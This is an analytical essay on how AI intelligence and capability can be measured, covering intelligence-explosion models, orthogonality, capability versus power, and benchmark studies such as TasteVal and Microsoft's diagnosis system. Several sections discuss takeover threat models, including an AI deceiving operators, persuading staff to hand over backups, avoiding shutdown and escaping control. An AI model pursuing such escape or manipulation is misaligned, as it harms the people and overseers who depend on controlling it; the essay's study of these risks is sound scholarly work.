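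The last objection depends most on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The measure for chess and Go was the Elo rating, so the gains would have been exponential in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites opponents to produce measures that show consistent exponential growth and says no plausible one has appeared. The odds of winning would qualify, but they prove little, because anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale. METR's time horizons, published a year later, are a better answer because they have grown exponentially in hours of human work, a unit that nobody chose in order to get that result. Even so, equal ratios of hours are not equal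 steps in difficulty.

Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks what a large ratio would mean. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks such people to specify the kind of intelligence they mean, and then to explain why a machine with a thousand times more of it than a person would have godlike powers. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that intelligence has grown only linearly.

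Bottlenecks don't depend on how we score intelligence, because they concern time. If nine-tenths of the work of designing a new machine becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Ord extends this idea by proving that a singularity is possible only if generation times, meaning the time each round of improvement takes, shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least a week, there can be no singularity, however much each machine improves on the last. Ord estimates that better pretraining takes months and that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades.

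This supports Thorstad against the most extreme forecasts, but with a minimum generation time, growth could still be exponential, or even faster, for a long while. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous merely by speeding up research tenfold, since each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Small causes and large effects

Much of the dispute between Thorstad and the defenders of the intelligence explosion concerns sizes that nobody has measured. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers noted that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.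 Thorstad also doubts that the difference was small, since Turing's achievement is itself evidence that his ability far exceeded other people's. Without a scale for design ability, we can't settle which of them is right.

Bostrom's version of the argument has a similar weakness. He defines a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If steady effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months, each doubling adds more units than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't steady, since keeping up the pace of improvement in chips took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But even with steady effort, whether recalcitrance falls would depend on the units. If we count each doubling as one unit, as on the second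 scale in the table, recalcitrance is constant.

Bostrom gets an intelligence explosion by adding feedback, in which the system does more and more of the work of improving itself. Feedback of that strength leads to a singularity at the same date on either scale. It is therefore better to ask whether the feedback will be strong enough than whether recalcitrance is falling, and recent replies to the sceptics focus on the first question.

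### Counting researchers

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) by separating a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also use evidence about machine learning to argue that the strong growth assumptions are plausible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on returns to software research as mixed, but says the returns are plausibly high enough for hyperbolic growth.

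Models of this kind usually replace intelligence with something countable. Ord explains how one group of them works. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, the growth of *A* is

rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β),

where *k* is a constant. The number λ is at most 1 and shows how much extra researchers add, given that some of them will duplicate each other's work. The number β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth is exponential if the two are equal. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and the model reaches a singularity. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer.

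This precisely answers Thorstad's point about ideas. Progress can accelerate even when ideas become harder to find (β is above zero), because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples from medicine and computer chips show that β is positive, but not that it exceeds λ for AI software. In those fields, better products also did not become additional researchers.

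The model assumes that copies of an AI count as extra researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of one excellent engineer would contribute about as much as the same number of new hires, since a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people. A critic replied that a firm staffed entirely by copies would have all of that engineer's blind spots. The critic is surely right about very large numbers of copies, but giving them different instructions and training might reduce the problem.

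Ord notes that a model of efficiency isn't a model of an intelligence explosion, and suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". The model may underestimate what would happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, which the model has no quantity to represent.

### Doublings of research speed

The AI Futures Project thinks the quality of research judgement will matter more than the number of workers. Its model tracks how far AI speeds up AI software research. A speed-up of ten means research advances ten times as fast as it would with human researchers alone.

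Speed-up avoids the problem with the three examiners because it compares the times needed to reach the same result. If people would need ten years to build a system without AI and one year with it, the ratio is ten whether we score that system as 16, 4 or 0.9375. We only need to know the order of the systems, so that we can recognise when researchers have built one at least as good.

The project models what would happen after AI fully automates AI research if only research taste kept improving. With Eli Lifland's median estimates, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last. But the estimates are very uncertain, and in 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster. In 17 percent, each takes at most 70 percent as long as the one before. Small differences in the ratio of each doubling time to the last have large effects over ten doublings, which multiply the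 speed-up by 1,024. The following times assume that the first doubling takes a year and the ratio never changes.

| Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30 percent shorter | 3.2 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 20 percent longer | 26 years |

The median case leaves out growth in computing power and further improvements in coding, which the full model includes and which make progress faster. It also ignores the limits of intelligence, which would make progress somewhat slower. It is therefore not a forecast that progress will slow down by this much. Even in the median case the speed-up keeps rising, so "diminishing" means only that research accelerates less quickly.

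The ratio depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and on the project's estimates of research taste. Those estimates come from human researchers and from AI's past progress through the human range. Although the model's output has a clear meaning beyond the human range, its inputs come from within it.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make a forecast of the same form. They give a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. This is much more informative than saying that intelligence will explode, but it still depends partly on a scale. We can identify three past years of progress by naming the best systems at the beginning and end, but to define three future years at the current pace, we need a measure on which that pace is steady. Existing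 measures differ on whether it is.

Speed-up, like an amount of human work, doesn't show whether the resulting systems are better, faster or just more numerous. It also measures only the pace of AI research, so a company's AI might double that pace ten times over and still be an ordinary negotiator. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kind of system excel at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. Chalmers's question about whether H rises with G therefore remains open for these models.

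### One word in two premises

Arguments that AI threatens human survival often combine the idea of an intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis. This is the thesis that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a superintelligence need not be kind or wise. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each part of the argument.

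Müller and Cannon argue that the claim about an intelligence explosion needs general intelligence, the kind that lets people ask whether a goal is worth reaching as well as find ways to reach it. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goal the agent has. If both premises use the general sense, a superintelligent machine could reflect on a foolish goal and drop it, so the orthogonality thesis looks false. If both use the instrumental sense, they see no reason to expect a machine that escapes human control. If each premise uses its own sense, the conclusion doesn't follow.

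The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the original argument against Müller and Cannon in 2021. One answer to their objection is that a mind can reflect on a goal without being moved to change it. A grandmaster can easily work out how to lose a game quickly and still play to win. Thorstad mentions that more intelligence might bring better moral reasoning and so weaken the case for the orthogonality thesis, but only if the machine also had suitable moral motivation. Defenders of the thesis say intelligence doesn't guarantee that motivation. Müller and Cannon can still say that some goals are hard to keep after thinking about them properly, as many people have found with their own. Whether this would be true of machines depends on how their motives work, which no measure of ability will show.

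The other answer is to use the instrumental sense throughout. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence in his argument is a matter of behaviour, and his version with G and H requires nothing that resembles human reflection. The models of research labour assume even less, since an AI that finds better training methods adds to the feedback whether or not it ever questions its goals. Using the instrumental sense removes the ambiguity from the first premise but also makes it a weaker claim, because an explosion in the ability to do AI research is not yet an explosion in the abilities a machine would need to escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or breaking into other computers.

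## What a gap in ability predicts about outcomes

Warnings that people could lose control of AI often rest on a comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and climb better, but their survival depends largely on what people do with forests. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. The argument is that if AI became far more capable than us, our future would depend on what the AI did. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their 2025 book that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

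This argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees climb better than humans, but climbing ability doesn't determine who clears the forest. An AI would likewise need an advantage only in the abilities that matter for control, such as acquiring money and computers, persuading people and avoiding being switched off. It could still be worse than us at writing novels. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, but reply that humans reached the moon despite the many limitations of human intelligence.

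The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is weaker evidence about how quickly power follows from ability. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had little effect on chimpanzees, although early humans' brains were probably about as good as ours. Farming, guns and chainsaws came later, so about the same gap in ability went with very different gaps in power. An AI might gain power faster, because it could start with everything people have written and the machines they have built. On the other hand, people design and test AIs and own the buildings they run in, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans.

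### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine can be defined as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, whether it is a rocket engine or a hamster in a wheel. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of their supplement, divides this work into predicting what will happen and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, though their internal workings have almost nothing in common.

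Predictions can be scored fairly objectively, but some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest answer has the highest average score. The total is also the same whether we ask about rain and wind as one question or two, because the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Splitting a question therefore can't change who is ahead, whereas splitting the planning test did, but someone still has to choose which events to ask about.

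Steering is harder to compare because, as with optimization power, the comparison depends on what the agent wants. As AI systems improve, their predictions should converge, since there is only one reality to predict. Their goals have no similar reason to converge with each other or with ours, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think greater capability won't by itself make AI safe.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that predicting something doesn't mean being able to control it. A weather model that can run experiments will make better forecasts than one that can't, but it can't stop the rain. The objection is right, and it also applies to steering, since a system can steer only what it can affect. Stockfish can beat anyone at chess, but it can't stop the loser from closing the laptop. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes a similar point about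 a novice playing a chess program, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse can't always predict its next move. But the same person can predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about a character much smarter than himself. As we come to think an agent is more capable, we become less sure what it will do and more sure that it will get what it wants.

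*Vingean uncertainty* explains the difference with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An apparent blunder by RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner, while the same move by Deep Blue makes you look for what you missed.

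This explains how someone can reasonably predict defeat by a superintelligence without being able to say how it would happen. Anyone who demands the exact plan is asking for the part we should expect to get wrong. But we can forecast that Deep Blue will win partly because we know that it is trying to win, the rules are fixed, both sides start with the same pieces, and it has beaten strong players before. For a contest between AI and humanity, we know much less about the AI's goals and starting position, and there have been no earlier contests. We might still guess that the AI would want energy and computers, since these help with many different goals, but we can't tell whether it could get them just from knowing that it is smarter.

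### Efficient relative to you

Economists call a market efficient if investors can't predict whether its prices are too high or too low. Yudkowsky applies the idea to minds. A system's estimates are efficient relative to you if you can't find a systematic error in them, and its actions are efficient relative to you if you can't find another option that would serve its goals better. *Advanced agent properties*, published on Arbital, a reference site that hosts much of his work on this, says an efficient agent "never makes a mistake you can predict". It can still make mistakes. A share price can turn out to be wrong by half, but you can't profit from the error unless you know beforehand whether the price is too high or too low.

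We can make this comparison without a unit of intelligence or a zero point, and we can test it. If a company's AI estimates the prices of a thousand houses, we can let surveyors bet that particular estimates are too high or too low. If they can't make money over many bets, the AI is efficient relative to them on those houses. The surveyors don't need to agree on what intelligence is or how much pricing houses counts towards it.

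An efficient system can be less accurate than an inefficient one. Suppose one system's forecasts of a bakery's sales are always two loaves too high, and another's miss by 20 loaves in a direction the baker can't predict. The first system isn't efficient relative to the baker, who can correct its forecasts by subtracting two. The second system is efficient relative to the baker because the baker knows nothing that would improve its forecasts.

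The comparison also doesn't measure the size of a lead. If you can't improve on the moves of a good club player, you can't improve on Stockfish's either, so both are efficient relative to you. Two agents can be efficient relative to each other if both play a game perfectly. And a system might be efficient relative to everyone at chess but make many obvious errors about people. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* requires an advanced agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as that of any human or human institution. This high standard resembles dominance, with the advantage that each comparison tests only whether people can improve on the system's answer.

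If an AI is efficient relative to you, a safety plan shouldn't depend on the AI missing something you have noticed. But this doesn't mean that the AI will win. In chess, a competent amateur with a king and queen can beat any program that has only a king, even though the amateur could never suggest a better move for that king. Arbital argues that ability can make up for a poor starting position, as when a superhuman Go program beats the world's best player despite a two-stone handicap. It then suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's armies with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The Go example shows that ability can overcome some handicaps, but not how large a handicap a given lead in ability could overcome in a war.

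An AI also doesn't have to be efficient to be dangerous. Even one that makes obvious mistakes can do harm if nobody is watching it. A reader of the same page commented that many of the safety problems discussed there arise with systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Current AI is more like those systems than like an agent that makes no predictable mistakes.

### When there is no room above us

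Some tasks have a ceiling, a result that no agent can improve on. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always force a draw, so even a superintelligence would draw every game against that child unless it used means outside the game, such as distraction or bribery. Chess probably has a ceiling too, but people play so far below it that programs can beat them easily.

Prediction can have a limit even when the rules are simple. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point, because that would require measuring its position to within less than the width of an atom.

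Suppose one observer measures the ball's starting position to the nearest millimetre, and another measures it to the width of an atom. The second observer is ten million times more precise but can predict only ten more bounces, since five to the tenth power is about ten million. How much this advantage helps depends on how far ahead the observers have to predict.

| Bounces ahead | Observer with millimetre precision | Observer with atomic precision |
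|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts the path | Predicts the path |
| 8 | Can't predict it | Predicts the path |
| 20 | Can't predict it | Can't predict it |

The same gap in ability matters at eight bounces, where only the more precise observer succeeds, but not at one, where both succeed, or at 20, where both fail. On a bounce chosen at random from the first hundred, the two observers would succeed about 2 and 12 percent of the time, apart from lucky guesses. That is a small difference given that one is ten million times as precise as the other. Anyone who saw only the results at 20 bounces would wrongly conclude that the observers were equally good.

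A system that can't predict events far ahead may still be able to influence them as they happen. A pinball player can't predict the ball's twentieth bounce, but can keep the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers. Similarly, a system that couldn't predict next year's market might still do well by reacting to each day's news faster than anyone else. How well it did would depend on how often it could act and how much effect each action had.

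### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list several limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a message takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth along its surface. Computation needs energy, and a finite space can hold only so much information. Experiments on living things or whole economies often have to run in real time, because no simulation is precise enough to replace them. Building things takes time and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Logic also imposes limits; for example, no computer can run AIXI.

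Some of these limits are less restrictive in practice. Finding the best route through thousands of towns can take an impractical amount of computing, but ordinary programs find routes that are nearly as good, and the difference rarely matters to a delivery company. Results about a problem's difficulty often describe the worst case, and the cases people need to solve may be much easier.

Genewein and colleagues also warn that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. We know that no AI can send a signal faster than light, but there might be a treatment for ageing that breaks no physical law and that nobody has thought of. Arbital compares us to people in the tenth century trying to work out the limits of twentieth-century technology. They would probably have ruled out aircraft and might have allowed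 a potion for eternal youth. If we can't see how to do something, that is weak evidence that it is impossible, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence could do it.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. They propose replacing intelligence with two concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do on a task. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and they think it matters more for AI's effects on society.

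Greater ability often doesn't bring more power or better results. A brilliant prisoner may have less power than an ordinary guard. American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although engineers could design something better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. For this reason, they don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence in the sense that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

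*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that intelligence has always been a way to get power. It accepts, citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. But powerful people hire physicists, and human intelligence produced the tools that give humanity its power. An AI could also hire people and other AIs. The paper concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need courage and goals. It predicts that computers won't need courage and will get their goals from us.

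Small advantages can add up to a lot of power if a system can use them repeatedly. Someone who wins 51 percent of even-money bets has barely better than even odds on any one bet, but about a 98 percent chance of finishing ahead after 10,000 bets of equal size. The same edge is almost useless to someone who can bet only once, or whom the bookmaker refuses to serve. How much power a system gains from its ability therefore depends on its access, which people may be able to restrict.

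External limits on an AI work only as long as people maintain them, so an AI much better than us at persuasion might need no other ability to get past them. Superior forecasting could also bring an AI power, though less visibly, through investments and well-timed decisions. This makes it important that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have little room to outperform people at either skill.

### Two predictions about forecasting and persuasion

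Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about election forecasting assumes that much of the error in forecasts can't be removed with the available information, and that good teams are already close to the lowest error possible. Suppose a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning, given all the available information. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster says 80 percent and has an average error of 0.16. A team that says 70 percent averages 0.17, and someone who always says 50 percent averages 0.25. An AI could therefore improve on the team by at most 0.01, however intelligent it is.

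Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that evolution on the savanna didn't select for the best possible forecasting ability, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their claim is about trained teams with tools and data, not brains, and they accept that better polling would reduce everyone's error. This is a fair answer to Alexander's point about evolution, but it doesn't show that the teams are near the limit.

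*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that we can't tell how random the world is from our own failures to predict it. It notes that people's accuracy at predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40 percent before AlphaFold, which reached about 90. The earlier plateau was therefore not the limit of what could be predicted. Elections may be different, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas a scandal in the last week can decide a close vote.

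In the latest forecasting results cited in the same reply, from the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 percent behind superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. A straight-line projection had the models catching up by the middle of 2027. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats this as a sign that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is failing. That is premature, because their prediction allows for models drawing level with the best people. It will be wrong if the models then go well past them, but if progress stops at about the same level, that will be good evidence for a ceiling.

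Their second prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The reply counters with a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the individual. This is evidence of real skill, but people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of earlier tests, in which even the larger sacrifices requested were things like donating a £20 bonus to charity.

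The reply also mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths are a serious reason for concern about what chatbots can do to vulnerable people, but they can't settle the prediction because these cases include no comparison between AI and trained human persuaders. A direct test would need people to have something substantial to lose, which is hard to arrange ethically. The persuasion prediction, which matters more for control, could therefore stay open for much longer than the forecasting prediction, which may have an answer within a year or two.

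### Powerful AI and slow institutions

The debate has since moved away from whether AI will be very capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers produced by the leading AI agents.

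Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups who usually disagree. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles between an invention and its use, and some of the industry's strongest critics fear that it will. In medicine, an optimist might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask whether they could be faster, for example by testing some drugs in computer simulations and reforming how regulators work.

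On this view, the same AI could have very different effects in two countries. Suppose it designs a good drug in a day instead of two years. If testing and approval take eight years in both countries, patients get the drug after about eight years instead of ten. If one country finds a safe way to cut testing and approval to two years, its patients get the drug after about two years, and about six of the eight years saved come from the regulator's change.

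Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this about drugs and still fear an AI that is trying to escape control, because it would have no reason to seek approval the way a company selling a medicine must. Institutions would slow it only if they could detect what it was doing and cut off its access to money, computers and people. Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. How much resilience would help depends on the attack. Offline backups would help a hospital recover if an AI wiped its records, but not if the AI had also persuaded staff to hand over the backups.

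## What a writer must specify

A hospital manager who hears that AI will soon be smarter than people still can't tell whether to pay for offline backups or for training staff to resist persuasion. That choice depends on what a particular system can do, what access it has, and which people it would be up against. A comparison needs seven items to guide such a decision. The claim "AI is better than accountants" omits all seven, and each omission causes a different mistake.

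- The system, with its tools and budget. A model that can use tax software and spend $50 on each return may do far better than the same model in a free chat window. If the writer leaves this out, readers credit the free version with the expensive version's results.
- The reference point, with its tools, time and numbers. Without these, one accountant working from memory for ten minutes can stand in for the whole profession.
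- The tasks and their weights. A system might be excellent at filling in returns and poor at noticing that a client is hiding income. Leaving out the tasks turns a result about returns into a result about accountancy.
- The measure and its type of scale. If clients only ranked the system and the accountants, the ranks can't show that it is twice as good. A reader who doesn't know that the numbers are ranks may work out a ratio anyway.
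- The size of the gap in that measure's units. A lead of one error in ten returns and a lead of one in a thousand both count as "better", but only the larger one may be worth changing accountants for.
- The consequence claimed. If the writer names none, readers supply their own, from lower fees to mass unemployment.
- The observation that would show the claim false. Without it, a defender can answer every failure by saying that the system is better at some other part of the job.

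A full version might read: "With tax software and $5 per return, model M finds 90 percent of the errors that examiners planted in 500 small-business returns, counting all errors equally. Forty working accountants with their usual software and an hour per return find 75 percent on average. Firms that run M before filing will therefore pay less in penalties. The claim is wrong if M's lead disappears on 500 new returns, or if firms that use M pay as much in penalties as similar firms that don't." This version is duller than the original, but an accountant could show that it is wrong.

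### An AI researcher 2.3 times as efficient

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to this standard. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The AI or human researcher describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100, a chip for training AI. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. The eight tasks are open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on.

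The measure is the chip time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This ratio is meaningful because chip time has a true zero. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The same runs also produced a much smaller ratio. Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1, and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Both figures can be right, because a model can match an expert's final result in less than half the time and then finish only a little higher. But the second figure depends on which weak solution sets the zero. If the raw scores were 50 for the weak solution, 60 for the expert and 61.4 for the model, the model would score 1.14. If the weak solution's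 raw score were 40 instead, the model would score 1.07.

The two measures also give different rates of progress. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Anyone who writes that improvement in AI's research taste is accelerating therefore has to say which measure they mean.

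Jaffe and Sherburn spread 24 experts over eight tasks, with at least two on each, and took the best attempt at each task. The model was therefore compared with the best of about three people on any one task, not the best of 24. None of the experts could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The multiplier applies to time on one chip. It doesn't mean the model could do as well with half as many chips, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result.

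Once a model passes the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, not on how far beyond the expert it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units. This extends the scale much as chess ratings do, through models that can be measured against both references. The conversion is rough because the ratio between two references can vary ninefold from task to task.

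The tasks also have a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The experts in that comparison could see the scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't.

*TasteVal* does not test the choice of which problem to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic built another test of taste, in which models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers' preferences determine the right answers, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with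 those answers about 77 percent of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers could therefore lose marks where it disagreed with them. *TasteVal* avoids this by scoring what the experiments achieved.

The figure of 2.3 doesn't show how soon superintelligence will arrive. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the multiplier grows as fast in a company's own research, where there are many more chips and the problems are messier, as it does on their eight tasks.

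### Better than which doctors?

Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with doctors on simulated cases in which each asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right in 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 percent for the doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent.

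Even with such a clear measure, "how many times better" has two answers. On the difficult cases, the system got 2.3 times as many right as the doctors, and the doctors got 3.8 times as many wrong as the system. Both ratios are meaningful, and a writer can make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report.

The doctors in the study were generalists who worked alone but could consult reference materials. Earlier, in June 2025, Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had put the system's accuracy on the same number of journal cases at up to 85 percent, "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. Those 21 doctors scored 19.9 percent and had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to help them, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The ratio of the system's accuracy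 to the doctors' fell from 4.3 in that test to 2.3 in the later study, almost entirely because the doctors' score rose.

UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle complex cases, and the study tested neither. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step toward "medical superintelligence". The result may be such a step, but a system could outperform every generalist in the study and still do worse than a good hospital team.

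The name MAI-DxO also doesn't fully identify the system. It coordinates several AI agents that run on a language model, and most of its accuracy comes from that model. GPT-5 with only a short prompt got 78.9 percent of the difficult cases right, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. Adding Microsoft's coordination raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved much more, from 46.4 to nearly 69 percent.

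Microsoft plans a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their ordinary treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. When the two disagree, someone will have to find out what was wrong with the patient. Otherwise the doctors' decisions would count as the correct answers, and the system could never score higher than the doctors.

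### Counting the jobs an AI could do

The AI Futures Project's model includes a milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI, defined by the share of remote jobs the AI could automate. This definition avoids some problems with lists of abilities, because a job already combines tasks in the proportions an employer needs, and an AI with one disabling weakness can't do the job however well it does the other tasks.

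The share of jobs an AI can do depends on how people count them. Imagine 100 remote occupations, ten of which employ half of all remote workers. An AI that could do only the other 90 would automate 90 percent of the occupations but half of the jobs. The list of jobs also needs a date, because firms stop hiring people for work that AI does well. If the list were updated to include only the jobs people still had, an AI could improve every year while its share fell.

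The definition also has to say how well the AI must do each job. An employer might replace a typical bookkeeper with a merely adequate system, which wouldn't dominate the best bookkeepers. Like a percentile, the share of remote jobs a system can do stops at 100 percent, so it can't rank systems that can do them all.

"Could automate" also differs from "has automated", because customers may prefer to deal with people and the law may require a human signature. A fair test of whether a system could automate jobs would place it in a random sample of them and have managers judge the work without knowing who did it. That would be expensive, but much less expensive than waiting for the whole economy to change.

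### Definitions that are meant to bind

In the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together, and a system might pass the first threshold years before the second.

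A petition can work despite this ambiguity, since people with different thresholds in mind can all sign it. But an official enforcing the ban would need to know which threshold applies, how large a lead is "significant", and how many scientists make a consensus.

The same draft bill quotes an earlier open letter, which asked companies to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Using a machine as the reference point lets examiners give it and a new model the same tests, but the letter still needed to specify a measure of power. For example, "more powerful than o3" would have covered GPT-4.5 if power were measured by prediction loss, but not if it were measured by a benchmark index.

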